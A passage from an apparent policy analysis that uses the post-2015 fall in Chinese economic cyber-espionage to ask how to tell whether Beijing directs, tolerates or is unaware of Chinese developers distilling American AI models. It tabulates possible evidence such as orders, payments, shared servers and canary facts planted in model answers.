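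People drew different conclusions from the same data. In a Reuters report that Fortune carried as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that Beijing appeared to be keeping its promise. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) said the study showed that the agreement had had only a small effect. Thirteen groups had broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the agreement. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody had expected such spying to disappear completely.

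The main reason to doubt that the agreement caused the decline is timing. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made his promise, and was steepest in the summer of 2015, before the two presidents met. Beijing may have promised to stop something it was already winding down.

American pressure is one explanation for the drop in Chinese economic espionage. Washington indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions in the summer of 2015. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, thought the drop had several causes, including the indictment and the embarrassment caused by a 2013 report from his own firm, Mandiant. He had an obvious interest in an explanation that credited his firm's report, even though FireEye's count of the drop went against the company's interests.

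Xi's changes at home are another possible explanation. FireEye described how his military reforms were centralising control of hacking. He may have wanted to stop officers from using army resources for private work, which would have reduced commercial theft even if Washington had done nothing. Lawfare suggested that both explanations could be true, because a state is not a single actor and American disclosures may have given Xi useful information about what people below him were doing. It had earlier considered three simpler possibilities, which were that the agreement had little substance, that Xi gave way to the threat of sanctions, or that Obama made secret concessions.

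Or the hacking may have become harder to see. The Strategist, an Australian security publication, described a move after late 2015 towards more selective and sophisticated operations, increasingly run by the Ministry of State Security and often in ways Beijing could plausibly deny. The ministry's record makes this believable. The Justice Department's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* reports that prosecutors later indicted three officers of its Hainan branch, accusing them of taking part in the theft of business secrets and research on infectious diseases. If better-hidden operations replaced clumsy ones, FireEye's count would fall by more than the theft did. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* says it is virtually impossible to know exactly how many intrusions are happening.

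MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports a theory that purely commercial spying may never have been a priority for China's central government. If so, Xi gave up little. FireEye's section "The Myth of the Monolith" offers some support for this, noting that some groups changed their operations while others carried on. Groups under a single command would probably have changed together, unless their commanders had given them different orders.

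The episode suggests that Beijing could reduce the hacking considerably when it wanted to, since the army groups that FireEye and the prosecutors had exposed were part of the state. It does not show that a promise caused the reduction.

A promise about distillation would be easier to test. Chinese regulators made no such promise at the Chengdu talks, but if Xi made one, American providers could count suspicious requests from each accused company before and after it. Hacking victims rarely have such good records. If requests from all of the companies fell sharply in the same month, that would suggest that Beijing could have stopped the practice all along, and so had at least tolerated it once it knew, but it would not show that Beijing had ordered it. The providers would also need to check whether the developers had merely hidden their requests better, perhaps by testing whether new Chinese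 models still picked up peculiarities of the latest American ones.

### Evidence that would tell the views apart

Several kinds of evidence could separate direction from tolerance or unawareness far better than anything now public. The table gives a judgement of each.

| Evidence | What it would favour | Who could obtain it | How it could be faked or misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry's order to extract skills from an American model | Direction, if it came before the campaign | Intelligence agencies, defectors, leakers | A forgery; a company that invents official backing |
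| State payments for the taking | Material support; direction if the contract names targets | Banks, the US Treasury, company accountants | A general subsidy that someone has relabelled |
| Accounts or servers that a state body runs for several companies | Material support or direction | American providers, the NSA | Traffic that outsiders send through a hacked government computer |
| Private distilled data that rival companies share | Coordination; direction only if officials arranged it | Providers, former employees | Planted files; a supplier that sold the same data to each |
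| Rewards or punishments for named companies | Encouragement if officials reward known distillers; earlier unawareness if they punish them promptly | Journalists, company staff | A prize for other work; a staged punishment |
| Guidance from the industry ministry | Tolerance if it permits collection; direction if it sets targets | Chinese developers, journalists | A strict public rule with private exemptions |
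| Action against resellers of access | Less tolerance; evidence against direction if the large developers also lose access | Providers, anyone who follows the sellers' prices | A few raids before a summit |

The date of an order or payment matters as much as its content. If a ministry signed a contract before the work began, it probably caused the work, but if it paid for a dataset that was already finished, it rewarded the company. Managers may also exaggerate a ministry's support to attract investors, so a company's internal memo that mentions official support is weaker evidence than a message from the official.

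Shared equipment is evidence of state direction only if a state body runs it. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* finds links between i-Soon and several Chinese hacking groups, and describes suppliers of this kind as "digital quartermasters" that provide shared tools. Groups that use the same tools are not necessarily under the same command, and neither are AI developers that share a reseller.

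American investigators could trace some of these networks themselves. CNAS points out that services such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests on to many models, hold records that link a request to a customer. A developer that runs its own routing software leaves no such records with anyone else. Lawsuits can also identify resellers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. It would be much harder to trace a payment from such people to a government office in Beijing.

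A provider could test whether Chinese companies share distilled data by putting a harmless invented fact into its answers to accounts it attributes to Moonshot. If a DeepSeek model repeated the fact, the data might have passed between the two companies. But DeepSeek could also have got it from one of Moonshot's published models, so the test would work only if the fact appeared in a DeepSeek model before Moonshot had released a model that could repeat it. Even then, both companies might have got the data from the same supplier. Reuters found that specialist workers in China prepare material from American models for training domestic ones, according to The Straits Times, and a business doing this work could sell the same dataset to both companies.

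Even when China punishes hackers, its motives can be unclear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* relays a report that China arrested some hackers before Xi's meeting with Obama. The arrests received no publicity in China, and the US government did not confirm them. Foreign experts with contacts among Chinese hackers suggested that those arrested had supplied the army with malicious software but did not work for it. Beijing might have been punishing people who had acted without permission, but it might equally have arrested a few contractors to satisfy Washington and protect the officers who hired them. A public trial of a large AI company's managers, with evidence that others could examine, would be a more convincing sign that Beijing wants to stop theft, because Beijing would lose something by holding it.

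The ministry's answer to the developers who reportedly asked it for guidance would be among the easiest evidence to obtain, since several companies would know it. A rule against organised collection would be evidence against state direction, but only if the ministry enforced it. One way to check is to see who loses access after a campaign against resellers. If students and small firms lost access to Claude but Alibaba and Moonshot kept collecting at the same rate, the large developers might have a protected route, which would make state direction or material support more likely, or they might just have better engineers.

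Some public evidence already suggests that Chinese officials are not completely unaware of distillation. A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, tricked Chinese models into revealing signs of foreign origin and ranked them by how suspicious they looked, according to the Jamestown Foundation's article on military distillation. Alibaba's Qwen-Max introduced itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. Officials could have read this paper as easily as the ones Reuters reviewed. The Jamestown Foundation notes, however, that some of this distillation may not have been adversarial.

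In her Senate testimony, Toner asked the FBI and the intelligence agencies to look for this kind of evidence. She wanted to know whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation, "with or without assistance from the government". She thus treats coordination among companies and government help as separate questions, which public accusations often merge.

She also asked whether private emails, messages or memos set out plans for distillation campaigns, other attempts to take American intellectual property, or the misuse of American models in cyberattacks. A developer's planning memo might record who proposed the campaign, who paid for it, and whether anyone worried about the regulator's reaction. But someone has to disclose it, and if Mahmood is right that DeepSeek's researchers have had to hand in their passports, fewer people who could describe such a memo are able to leave China.

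Her last question was whether a "defend forward" approach could detect or prevent distillation. "Defend forward" is an American military term for disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, which can mean entering foreign networks. American operators inside a Chinese developer's systems might find orders and payments that would settle whether the Chinese state supported the distillation. The US government would then have to weigh publishing them against the risk of revealing how it got in.
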